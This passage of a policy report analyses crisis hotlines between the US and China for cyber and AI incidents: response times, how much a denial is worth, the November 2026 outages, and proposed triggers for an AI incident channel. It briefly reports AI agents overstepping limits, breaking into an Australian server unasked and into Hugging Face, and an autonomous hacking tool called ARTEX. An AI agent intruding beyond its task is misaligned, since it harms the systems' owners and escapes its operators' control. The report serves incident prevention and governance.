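| US–China cyber hotline | Law enforcement and security officials | "Timely" answers to requests, no public deadline | Not public | None public | Only as computer incidents |
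| US–China Defense Telephone Link | Defence ministers and senior officers | 24 hours to accept or refuse a call, voluntary | About 24 hours in 2009 | Yes, but China has refused or ignored calls | No specific provision |
| UN directory | Diplomats and engineers | No | 64% of contacts answered a test email within 48 hours | Russia says others ignored its requests | Only as computer incidents |
| Links between CERTs | Engineers | No | No public figures | Routine | In practice, yes |
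| Regional lists | Mostly diplomats and engineers | No; the Asian procedure suggests 48 hours | No public response rates | Ransomware attacks of 2022 in the Americas | Only as computer incidents |
| US–China AI channel | Not public | Not public | No known test | None | Yes, but with no public definition of "incident" |

The UN figure is the only public response rate for these channels, and it comes from an email that made no accusations. The lack of rules for AI is a less serious problem than slow or unconvincing replies, because a caller can report a failing hospital network without knowing what caused it.

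### Thirty-eight hours against four

If t1 to t5 are the hours that the five steps of a crisis exchange take, from noticing an event to acting on the answer, the exchange can prevent the harm only if

t1 + t2 + t3 + t4 + t5 < H

where H is the number of hours from the start of the intrusion to the harm. To prevent a mistaken retaliation, the condition is easier to meet:

t2 + t3 + t4 + t5 < R

Here R is the number of hours between noticing the intrusion and deciding to retaliate. It excludes the time it takes to notice the intrusion, because a government can't retaliate before then.

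AI has shortened H. On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free program that connects an AI model to hacking tools and lets it carry out most of an intrusion by itself. According to its *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), some intrusions went from initial targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours. The program's heavy, conspicuous traffic may set off alarms early, but defenders then have little time to coordinate before the attackers reach their goal. People with few skills can also use it against many targets at once. In one case, attackers who compromised a backup service gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

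The quickest intrusions take three hours, though stronger defences might slow an agent down. To test the channels against that pace, suppose an AI agent enters a hospital's network from a server abroad. It has administrator access after three hours and starts deleting files after four. The hours in this table are illustrative, except for the time for an answer, which is the Defense Telephone Link's limit for accepting or refusing a call.

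| Step | Hours taken | Hours since the intrusion began |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the intrusion | 2 | 2 |
| Choose whom to ask | 4 | 6 |
| Clear and send the message | 6 | 12 |
| Get an answer | 24 | 36 |
| Act on it | 2 | 38 |

The agent starts deleting files while officials are still working out whom to call. Even if the other government answered within one hour instead of 24, the exchange would take 15 hours. A faster connection would save even less time, because sending the message takes minutes, and officials spend most of the six hours in the third step agreeing on what to say.

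Engineers could do better. If the hospital's national CERT took two hours to find and write to its foreign counterpart, and that team took four more to get the server disconnected, the agent would lose its connection eight hours after the intrusion began. It would have been deleting files for four hours by then, so if deleting them all took a day, most would survive. The hospital could save even more by unplugging its own network, which needs no permission from abroad.

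### Does the call have to beat the attack?

Defenders of hotlines can reply that a call is meant to keep the victim from retaliating against the wrong country or too harshly, not to stop the intrusion itself. Governments usually take far longer than 36 hours to decide how to retaliate. In 2016, the United States announced expulsions and sanctions 83 days after publicly blaming Russia for the email thefts. It imposed new sanctions on North Korea more than five weeks after hackers wrecked Sony Pictures' computers in November 2014. Both intervals were long enough for several exchanges, even slow ones.

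This reply is mostly right in peacetime, but it is weaker once fighting has begun, because a government whose forces are already firing has less to decide. In May 2019, during several days of fighting with Hamas, Israel said it had stopped a Hamas cyberattack and then bombed the building that it said the hackers worked from.

Sanctions are also a slow form of retaliation. A victim may want to break into the foreign server simply to stop an attack, an approach that American military doctrine favours. A military cyber unit that already had access to the server could do this within hours. The server's owners may see the break-in as an unprovoked attack, particularly if they did not know that anyone was misusing the server. For this kind of response, R may be close to H, and a diplomatic exchange would come too late for both.

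R would shrink further if governments let software respond automatically. A defensive AI agent with permission to disable hostile machines abroad could act before any official reads the alert.

### What a denial is worth

If the call gets through and the other government denies any involvement in the intrusion, how much should that reassure the caller?

The answer depends on how often innocent and guilty governments would give the same reply. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 incidents, with all percentages chosen for illustration, the victim sees a 30 per cent chance that a particular state ordered the operation. That estimate is accurate, so the state is guilty in 300 of the incidents. In this example, innocent states always deny involvement and guilty ones deny it 95 per cent of the time. If the victim asks for technical logs, 80 per cent of innocent states and 20 per cent of guilty ones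 share them.

| The state's response | Guilty states that respond this way | Innocent states that respond this way | Chance that a state responding this way is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies involvement | 285 | 700 | 29% |
| Shares its logs | 60 | 560 | 10% |
| Does not share its logs | 240 | 140 | 63% |

A denial lowers the caller's suspicion only from 30 per cent to 29, because guilty states would deny involvement almost as often as innocent ones. Moscow's denial in 2016 and Beijing's in 2025 were of little use for the same reason. Shared logs lower the suspicion to about 10 per cent, because far fewer guilty states would hand them over.

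The value of logs depends on how hard they are to fake. If guilty states shared forged logs 60 per cent of the time, sharing would reduce the suspicion only to 24 per cent. A victim can make forgery harder by comparing the logs with its own records, since the times and addresses of the connections should match.

The last row of the table shows that in 140 of the 1,000 incidents, an innocent state fails to share its logs and looks twice as suspicious as before. It may want to protect its secrets, or it may have no logs to share. Early in an accident involving a private company's AI agent, most innocent governments would have no logs, as Washington would have had none before OpenAI found the Australian breach in its own files. A victim would therefore be wrong to treat early silence as a sign of guilt.

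A government that is more suspicious to begin with is harder to reassure. If its suspicion starts at 80 per cent, a denial lowers it only to 79, and shared logs only to 50. Evidence that would settle the matter between friendly governments could leave enemies undecided, even if both sides behaved the same way in each case.

The tools used in an attack may be weak evidence of who carried it out, as ARTEX shows. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that both criminals and states use ARTEX, and that the press has identified its developer as a Chinese engineer, who denies responsibility for crimes committed with it. Attackers can connect it to American or Chinese models. The attackers whose systems researchers examined mostly chose Chinese models, partly because they are cheap and have few safeguards, according to the FBI. Thieves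 used ARTEX against South Korean financial institutions, and hackers whom Microsoft considers probably linked to China used it in the attack on the backup service, according to Raw Story's *'Seems like something'* (2026). An investigator who found a Chinese tool running a Chinese model would therefore have only slight grounds for suspecting the Chinese government.

### Six days of outages in November 2026

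Between November 12 and 17, 2026, the US government repeatedly had to judge whether a failure was an attack. According to *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026), Microsoft's email and office services had a widespread outage on Thursday, and a nationwide halt to flights followed on Friday. On Monday, several large banks had problems. On Tuesday, maintenance disrupted part of the internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles both electronic spying and defence against it.

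There was also one real attack on Monday, when hackers used a flaw in Optimizely, a service for improving websites, to insert malicious code into the sites of at least 178 organisations. The FBI had published its ARTEX warning on Friday, the day flights stopped, but officials linked none of the outages to it.

The halt to flights was the most alarming failure. It lasted more than four hours, according to ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026), and was the longest since the attacks of September 11, 2001. CBS News' *A timeline of Trump administration's response to FAA ground stop* (2026) reports that President Trump knew within 30 minutes. The White House activated its Situation Room, and the FBI director, the director of national intelligence and the Defense Department joined a conference call because they feared another country had attacked, according to Ma's *FAA telecom problems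 that triggered the ground stop were so alarming* (2026).

They had good reason to worry. The United States had gone to war with Iran, which had threatened to retaliate through computer networks. The fault also resembled an attack in which hackers flood a network with traffic, because routers across the air traffic control system were receiving more than 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Suspicion spread outside government on the day of the halt, when Tian (2026) asked in the headline of *Air traffic control, phone systems and emails are all down* whether the failures and a Chinese espionage scandal had "a common answer".

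The cause appears to have been a contractor's work in El Dorado, Arkansas, where a technician was replacing a copper line with fibre. The system began working properly again once the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found the site and took it offline. Intelligence agencies had looked for the online chatter and traces that usually accompany an attack, but found none.

A hotline would have been too slow to limit the harm. If the exchange had followed the timetable in the hospital example, the answer from abroad would have arrived more than a day after flights resumed. That would have been soon enough to affect a decision to retaliate, but there is no public sign that Washington was considering retaliation.

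Officials would also have learned very little from the answer. If they had thought there was a 30 per cent chance that Iran was responsible, an Iranian denial would have lowered it to 29 per cent, and they would have had to ask Russia and China as well. Disconnecting one site in Arkansas and watching the network recover was far more informative, because a recovery was likely if a faulty installation had caused the trouble and unlikely if a foreign government had.

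Even so, officials could not quickly rule out a cyberattack. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on Friday night that "there's nothing certain right now". On Sunday, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said there was no indication of a hack but that the FBI might still find something (Ma, 2026, *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have*). Investigators had not yet found the root cause, and they could not explain why a router installed weeks earlier in Amarillo, Texas, had started malfunctioning at the same moment as the one in Arkansas.

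On November 18 the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a House committee that the outages were separate and not "a coordinated or state-sponsored attack" (The Straits Times, *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*, 2026). Mullin told the same hearing he was 98 per cent confident that no adversary was responsible. He had earlier claimed "complete certainty", according to Raw Story. He had also said on television that AI might be to blame (Matishak, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, 2026). A foreign government would have found it hard to tell from these statements whether Washington was about to accuse it.

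*Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin together for the first time on November 19. A crisis channel might have been more useful for telling Beijing and Moscow that Washington's alarm was a precaution than for asking whether they had caused the outages.

The government was also under pressure at home. According to *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026), members of both parties demanded briefings, and the activist Laura Loomer blamed foreign adversaries without evidence. In a tenser week, such pressure could make a president less willing to wait.

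This was a fairly easy case for American investigators because the faulty equipment was in the United States and belonged to a government contractor that had good reason to cooperate. If a foreign company's AI agent had caused the outage, the best evidence would have been abroad, and investigators might have needed another government's help to get it.

Innocent failures of this kind may become more common. Clayton told the committee that organisations were patching and upgrading their systems faster because of advances in computing, and that the public should expect some disruption. Adam Segal argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing* (2026) that people hurrying to fix systems are accidentally breaking them. If AI leads to both more attacks and more rushed repairs, an outage alone will be poor evidence of either.

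*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts as AI becomes more autonomous and harder to understand. In November the American government considered a hostile act as an explanation and rejected it within about a day, though it kept investigating. That is mildly reassuring, but the evidence pointing to Arkansas was unusually clear.

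### What exercises and wargames have found

The OSCE and UN exercises are weak evidence of how governments would behave under suspicion, because the participants were there to practise and faced no real accusations.

Two unofficial games between Americans and Chinese came closer to a real dispute. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and a Beijing institute linked to Chinese intelligence ran them in 2011 with officials from both governments, The Guardian reported in 2012. In the first game, each side described what it would do if a sophisticated computer virus hit its systems. In the second, the players knew that the attack had come from the other side's country. James Lewis, who was involved on the American side, said that the first game had gone well and the second not so well. Two games are limited evidence, but the result fits the experience of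 real governments, which have found it easier to cooperate against criminals than to discuss each other's operations.

A much larger study, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) by Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues, tested how uncertainty affects decisions. In its game, 580 players formed teams and acted as a country's leaders in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that worked against the rival's nuclear command system, and whether its own system had a weakness the rival might exploit. Having the cyber weapon was more dangerous than having the weakness, because overconfidence in the weapon encouraged teams to plan more aggressive attacks on the rival's forces. Fear of the weakness did not push teams into using nuclear weapons first.

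That finding supports the view that worried leaders usually wait, which would leave time for a call. But vulnerable teams in the study were also drawn to automating their response or giving subordinates advance authority to launch. Either step would leave much less time for a call to change the decision.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by the American research institute RAND, looks at automation more directly through a wargame. Players managed a crisis in East Asia in which the armed forces relied heavily on autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. The report is based on a single game about military forces, so it shows that such an outcome is plausible but not how likely it is.

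None of these studies compared teams with a hotline to otherwise identical teams without one. Until someone does, the evidence that a channel changes decisions in a cyber crisis will come from a few historical episodes, most of which can be interpreted in more than one way.

### Using the channel to deceive, stall or spy

A government can also use a crisis channel to deceive the state at the other end. In the weeks before the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev falsely assured the Kennedys that the weapons going to Cuba were purely defensive. He did so through Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington who carried private messages to them. The lie was more useful because the Kennedys had come to trust Bolshakov.

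Stalling is even easier than lying. A guilty government can reply that it takes the matter seriously and needs another day to investigate. At the pace of the fastest intrusions the FBI describes, an agent working on one network at a time could take control of eight more in that day. Even if the victim doesn't trust the reply, it can limit the damage by continuing to defend itself while it waits and by setting a deadline for an answer.

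Impostors can abuse the channels too. In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style in messages to three foreign ministers, according to a State Department cable that the press obtained. Because the UN directory has no secure messaging system, an official who receives an urgent call has to find a way to check who is speaking, which further slows an already slow exchange. The OSCE's network reduces the risk of impersonation for its members.

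The risk of giving away intelligence is harder to manage, because AI could help a guilty government react faster to whatever a request for help reveals. A human team might need days to move to new servers and change its methods, but an AI agent could do much of that work within hours. The victim could remove the intruder before calling, but by then it might have decided whether to retaliate.

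## Proposed designs for AI incident channels

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents but had published no rules for it. Researchers in both countries have suggested rules, but they disagree about whether the two governments need an emergency line or regular meetings, which events should trigger a message, who should take part, and whether the channel should cover the armed forces.

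### An emergency line or regular meetings

Ruhl's 2024 proposal allowed for either a new hotline or an agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones. The more ambitious part was an accord modelled on the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, under which each side could also announce large training runs (the computing work that produces a new AI model) and new military systems that use AI. These announcements would be much harder to secure than a hotline, because a government that announces a training run reveals its companies' progress to its rival, and both governments treat that progress as a matter of national security.

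Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, ask for less. They work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and published provisional recommendations after the May 2026 summit. Their line would be voluntary and would carry only technical information about incidents. They want a new one because they see four gaps in the existing lines:

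- **Speed:** the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice of a call.
- **Expertise:** the people who answer may be unable to judge what an AI incident means.
- **Protocols:** neither government has definitions or procedures to fall back on.
- **Resilience:** China has let lines go quiet to show displeasure.

Lack of expertise is a better argument than speed. An officer who knows ships and aircraft could pass on a message about a runaway AI agent, but probably couldn't answer follow-up questions. The complaint about speed is a little unfair, since either side can skip the notice in a crisis.

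Elmgren and Koh would have civilian agencies run the line to make it more resilient. The State Department, which already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, could lead, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with the leading AI developers. China's Foreign Ministry could work with the country's internet regulator, which oversees security assessments of models before release. So far, the Treasury has led for the United States instead.

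Past experience only modestly supports hosting incident channels in civilian bodies. Beijing suspended climate talks as well as military ones in 2022, and the military's maritime meetings have been fairly durable.

Elmgren and Koh expect American critics to object that China will demand concessions in return for taking part. They reply that neither side can use the channel to extract concessions if both think they need it, and they see signs that both do. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed Washington, and Xi Jinping has spoken of "technological loss of control". China's 2025 emergency plan also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But the plan covers domestic emergencies, so it is weak evidence that Beijing would tell Washington about one.

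Godek and Elmgren, also writing for IAPS, propose a standing dialogue modelled on the maritime meetings. Participants would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, write the procedures for urgent notices, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cyber security specialists and industry representatives. The two IAPS designs complement each other, since participants in the dialogue could write the rules for using the line. The reviews may be the most valuable part, because after a false alarm each side could learn what the other had believed and why.

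Kelly and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States, argue in their title that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Unofficial contact can help build that habit. Kelly and Beall's *Ahead of Beijing* describes their quiet preparatory work in Shanghai and Beijing, where they tested frameworks and looked for common ground.

The same institute runs CATALINK, a project to build a resilient global communications system that would help prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. Such a system would be useful if an AI agent, or a government trying to stop one, had brought down the networks that ordinary messages use, though it couldn't make an unwilling government answer.

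A government can also use meetings as an excuse for inaction, pointing to its dialogue with Beijing when voters ask why it has not regulated AI companies at home. Stokes and Remler (2026), at the Center for a New American Security, argue that talks on military AI are worth having even if they fail, because Washington would look responsible and Beijing uncooperative. That would help Washington's reputation but would not make an accident less likely.

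Senator Maria Cantwell proposes a better design that combines the channel with domestic rules. According to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026), her October plan would set up a secure line modelled on the Moscow hotline. It would also impose enforceable safety standards and require independent testing and reporting of serious failures.

### What should trigger a message

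Gomez and colleagues have done the most detailed work on triggers. They drew up eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, then tested them on ten cases.

| Criterion | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did an AI system help to cause the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, as some do with military uses? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? |
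| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should judge them together? |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require other countries' help? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a fault that affects other systems or countries? |

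Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run the model. An incident goes straight to "escalate", which means that governments should coordinate, if it meets criterion 3 or if it both causes severe harm and spreads across borders. A lesser incident may lead to an "alert", which is for sharing information, and assessors discard the rest.

One test case was a leak at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which are digital keys that let software log in. The case meets the first two criteria but none of the conditions for immediate escalation. The actual harm rates only 2 or 3, too low to trigger an alert by itself. The case still results in an alert under the near-miss criterion, because the harm could have reached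 4 or 5 if criminals had exploited the leak.

Five of the ten incidents were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. The espionage campaign of 2025 was escalated immediately, although spying does not clearly meet any of the three conditions in criterion 3. The paper acknowledges that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. The Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets was discarded because it fell outside the scope. Two nuclear-armed rivals could hardly ignore military incidents in the same way.

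Gomez and colleagues' main warning about triggers is against laws that require confirmed harm before an incident must be reported. Under California's SB 53, a leak of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The EU's AI Act also requires harm in most cases. But a developer who discovers a leak usually can't see the damage, because it happens on other people's systems, so the early warning may never go out. Gomez and colleagues prefer the World Health Organization's rule for smallpox, under which even a single case must be reported.

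They also left the attacker's intent out of the trigger, because assessors can rarely establish it in the first hours. Health authorities likewise report an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Other proposals take intent into account. Elmgren and Koh would handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other mechanisms. In Zhu (2026), *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, Fred Teng of the America China Public Affairs Institute wants an emergency channel for AI-enabled attacks on critical systems. Leaving intent out seems wiser, since a government that must rule out an attack before using the line will usually be too late.

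The Australian breach of 2026 would be escalated under criterion 3 if "loss of developer control" covers an agent that breaks into a server unasked. Otherwise, it might get only an alert. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as one that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response, so the breach would probably not count. The American proposal of September 2026 was for incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), so the breach might not have qualified there either. Yet if the portal had been Chinese, Beijing could easily have mistaken the intrusion for espionage.

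A low threshold produces false alarms. If the two governments exchanged 200 messages a year and two of them mattered, staff who assumed every message was harmless would be right 99 per cent of the time. They might then be slow to notice a real warning, as Services Australia was. The best remedy is to separate the levels, so that alerts go into a routine report and only escalations ring a phone at night. Routine traffic also provides the regular non-emergency exchanges that Elmgren and Koh want in order to keep the line working.

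### Who should be on the line

Xiao of Tsinghua University describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies and universities know most about the risks of advanced AI, but only governments can manage a national crisis. To close it, Godek and Elmgren would give industry seats in their dialogue, while Elmgren and Koh would rely on CAISI's existing ties with developers. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* also recommends bringing in outside experts. None of these proposals would let a company warn a foreign government directly, which is what OpenAI needed to do in Australia. A company could write to its own government and the victim's national computer emergency response team (CERT) at the same time.

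Companies will hesitate to give warnings because these can be used against them in court. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how some reporting rules deal with this problem and how quickly companies must report.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
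| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York | Safety incident | 72 hours |

The EU code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies somewhat more willing to report, but they could still face fines or lawsuits over the incident itself, so their lawyers will want to review the report first. None of the deadlines is short enough to help stop a fast-moving agent, but even five days would have been much faster than the four weeks OpenAI took in the Australian case.

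Computer emergency response teams (CERTs) belong on the list because they can get a hostile server disconnected, and China's CERT has already helped write the country's AI safety framework. The main objection is again that a warning may reveal a flaw to intelligence services.

Xiao wants the two governments to notify each other of AI vulnerabilities, but a warning about a flaw can easily turn into an accusation. In an example Xiao gives, China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the product internally. In an emergency, the sender can usually leave out the details of the flaw, because the victim first needs to know which machine to block. Those details can go to the product's maker, and to everyone else once there is a fix.

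Including other states is harder. Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to the United States and China, at least at first, because the two countries lead in AI and a smaller group is easier to coordinate. But the Australian breach affected neither government's networks, and in one of Ruhl's scenarios the runaway system comes from a laboratory in a third country. In such cases, the two governments could share what they knew, but neither would have the logs.

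Cooperation across borders does not always require governments. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain them, according to Xiao.

### Should the channel cover the armed forces?

Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University proposes a separate military hotline for AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI will respond automatically to suspicious activity and the other country will mistake the response for an attack. A government could use the hotline to say that the operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating, as would often be the case in the first hours. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the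 two countries don't use the phrase for different degrees of autonomy.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, who took part in the same unofficial dialogue, proposes that only humans be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. The rule is sensible, but it could discourage honest reporting, because a government that reported an attack by its own AI system acting alone would also be admitting that it had broken the rule.

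Chinese specialists disagree on how ambitious to be. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao advises against rushing into substantive military dialogues and sees more room for work on civilian risks. Qi Haotian, in the same collection, wants regular communication about military AI and prompt contact after accidents. In a separate article, Xiao proposes starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building on them as the dialogue matures. Xiao also suggests listing kinds of infrastructure to protect and AI-enabled cyber activities to rule out.

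*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) proposes applying existing rules in Europe to AI incidents. Under the OSCE's Vienna Document, a state whose forces are involved in a hazardous military incident should inform the others, and any affected state can ask for an explanation. For example, if a military drone's navigation software failed and the drone crossed a border, its owner would tell the neighbour through an established contact. States could also record where such incidents happened and what went wrong on the OSCE Communications Network, and demonstrate new AI-equipped weapons to one another.

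Miotto does not ask states to let rivals inspect their military software, which they are unlikely to do. A neighbour that sees a drone at its border cares more about why it is there than how its software works. Russia's behaviour is a bigger obstacle. Miotto thinks the war in Ukraine makes a formal update of the document unlikely and suggests that states apply its provisions to AI voluntarily. Friendly governments might, but Russia has already refused consultations under the existing rules. The proposal also covers only weapons on the document's list, such as tanks and combat aircraft, so it would not apply to a company's AI agent in a hospital network.

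### A sample first message

Qi would have officials use the channel only to check whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", not to settle blame. Qi suggests a short template covering the time window, the affected sector, confidence in attribution, signs of spoofing and the steps taken to contain the problem.

The draft below adds the fields a receiver would need to act. In this invented case, the United States is warning China about an American company's AI agent.

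| Field | Sample entry | Why the receiver needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Duty officer, message 1. Call back on the number you hold to confirm | To rule out an impostor |
| Urgency | Happening now. Please acknowledge within one hour | To decide whom to wake |
| Time window | First seen 02:10 UTC, last seen 04:40 UTC | To search the right logs |
| Affected sector | One hospital network in Chengdu, possibly others | To warn the right people |
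| Activity | A US company's AI agent is deleting files. Server addresses attached | To block the traffic |
| Confidence | High that the agent is the company's. Cause unknown. No sign so far that a government agency was involved | To separate facts from guesses |
| Signs of spoofing | None found. Sample log entries attached | To compare with its own records |
| Containment | The company cut off the agent's access at 04:50 UTC. Copies may still be running | To know what danger remains |
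| Request | Block the addresses, keep your logs and tell us whether the deletions have stopped | To know what to do first |
| Next update | 06:00 UTC, even if there is no news | To avoid misreading silence |

Qi would include a field for the sender's confidence in its attribution, whereas the IAPS researchers Elmgren and Koh do not want the channel used for attribution at all. The draft identifies whose agent was involved, which engineers can check, but makes no firm claim about who gave the orders. The log entries matter more than the draft's sentence about the government's agencies, because a guilty government could send the same sentence.

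The sender should be able to leave fields blank. If ministers approved the template in advance, a duty officer could send it without waiting hours for others to agree on the wording. But an early message will sometimes be wrong, as OpenAI's first notice to Australia seems to have been wrong about credentials. If the sender has promised a second message, a correction in it looks less like a cover-up.

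### What governments have taken up

| Proposed element | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A line for AI incidents | The United States and China agreed on one in September but have not announced its opening |
| A regular dialogue | Agreed, with no public record of a session |
| Triggers for a message between states | None public |
| Technical agencies as hosts | None named |
| Seats for companies or CERTs | None announced |
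| A military hotline for AI | Neither government had endorsed Jiang's plan by mid-September; the two have since agreed to sign a broader memorandum on military crisis communication |
| Human control of military AI | The presidents agreed on a general principle in November, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| The Vienna Document | No known update for AI |

Elmgren and Koh concede that neither country has a well-developed system for reporting AI incidents at home, but they argue that waiting for one could take too long. They are probably right. But companies that report under California's law notify the state government, not the US Treasury, so the American side may often have nothing to send.
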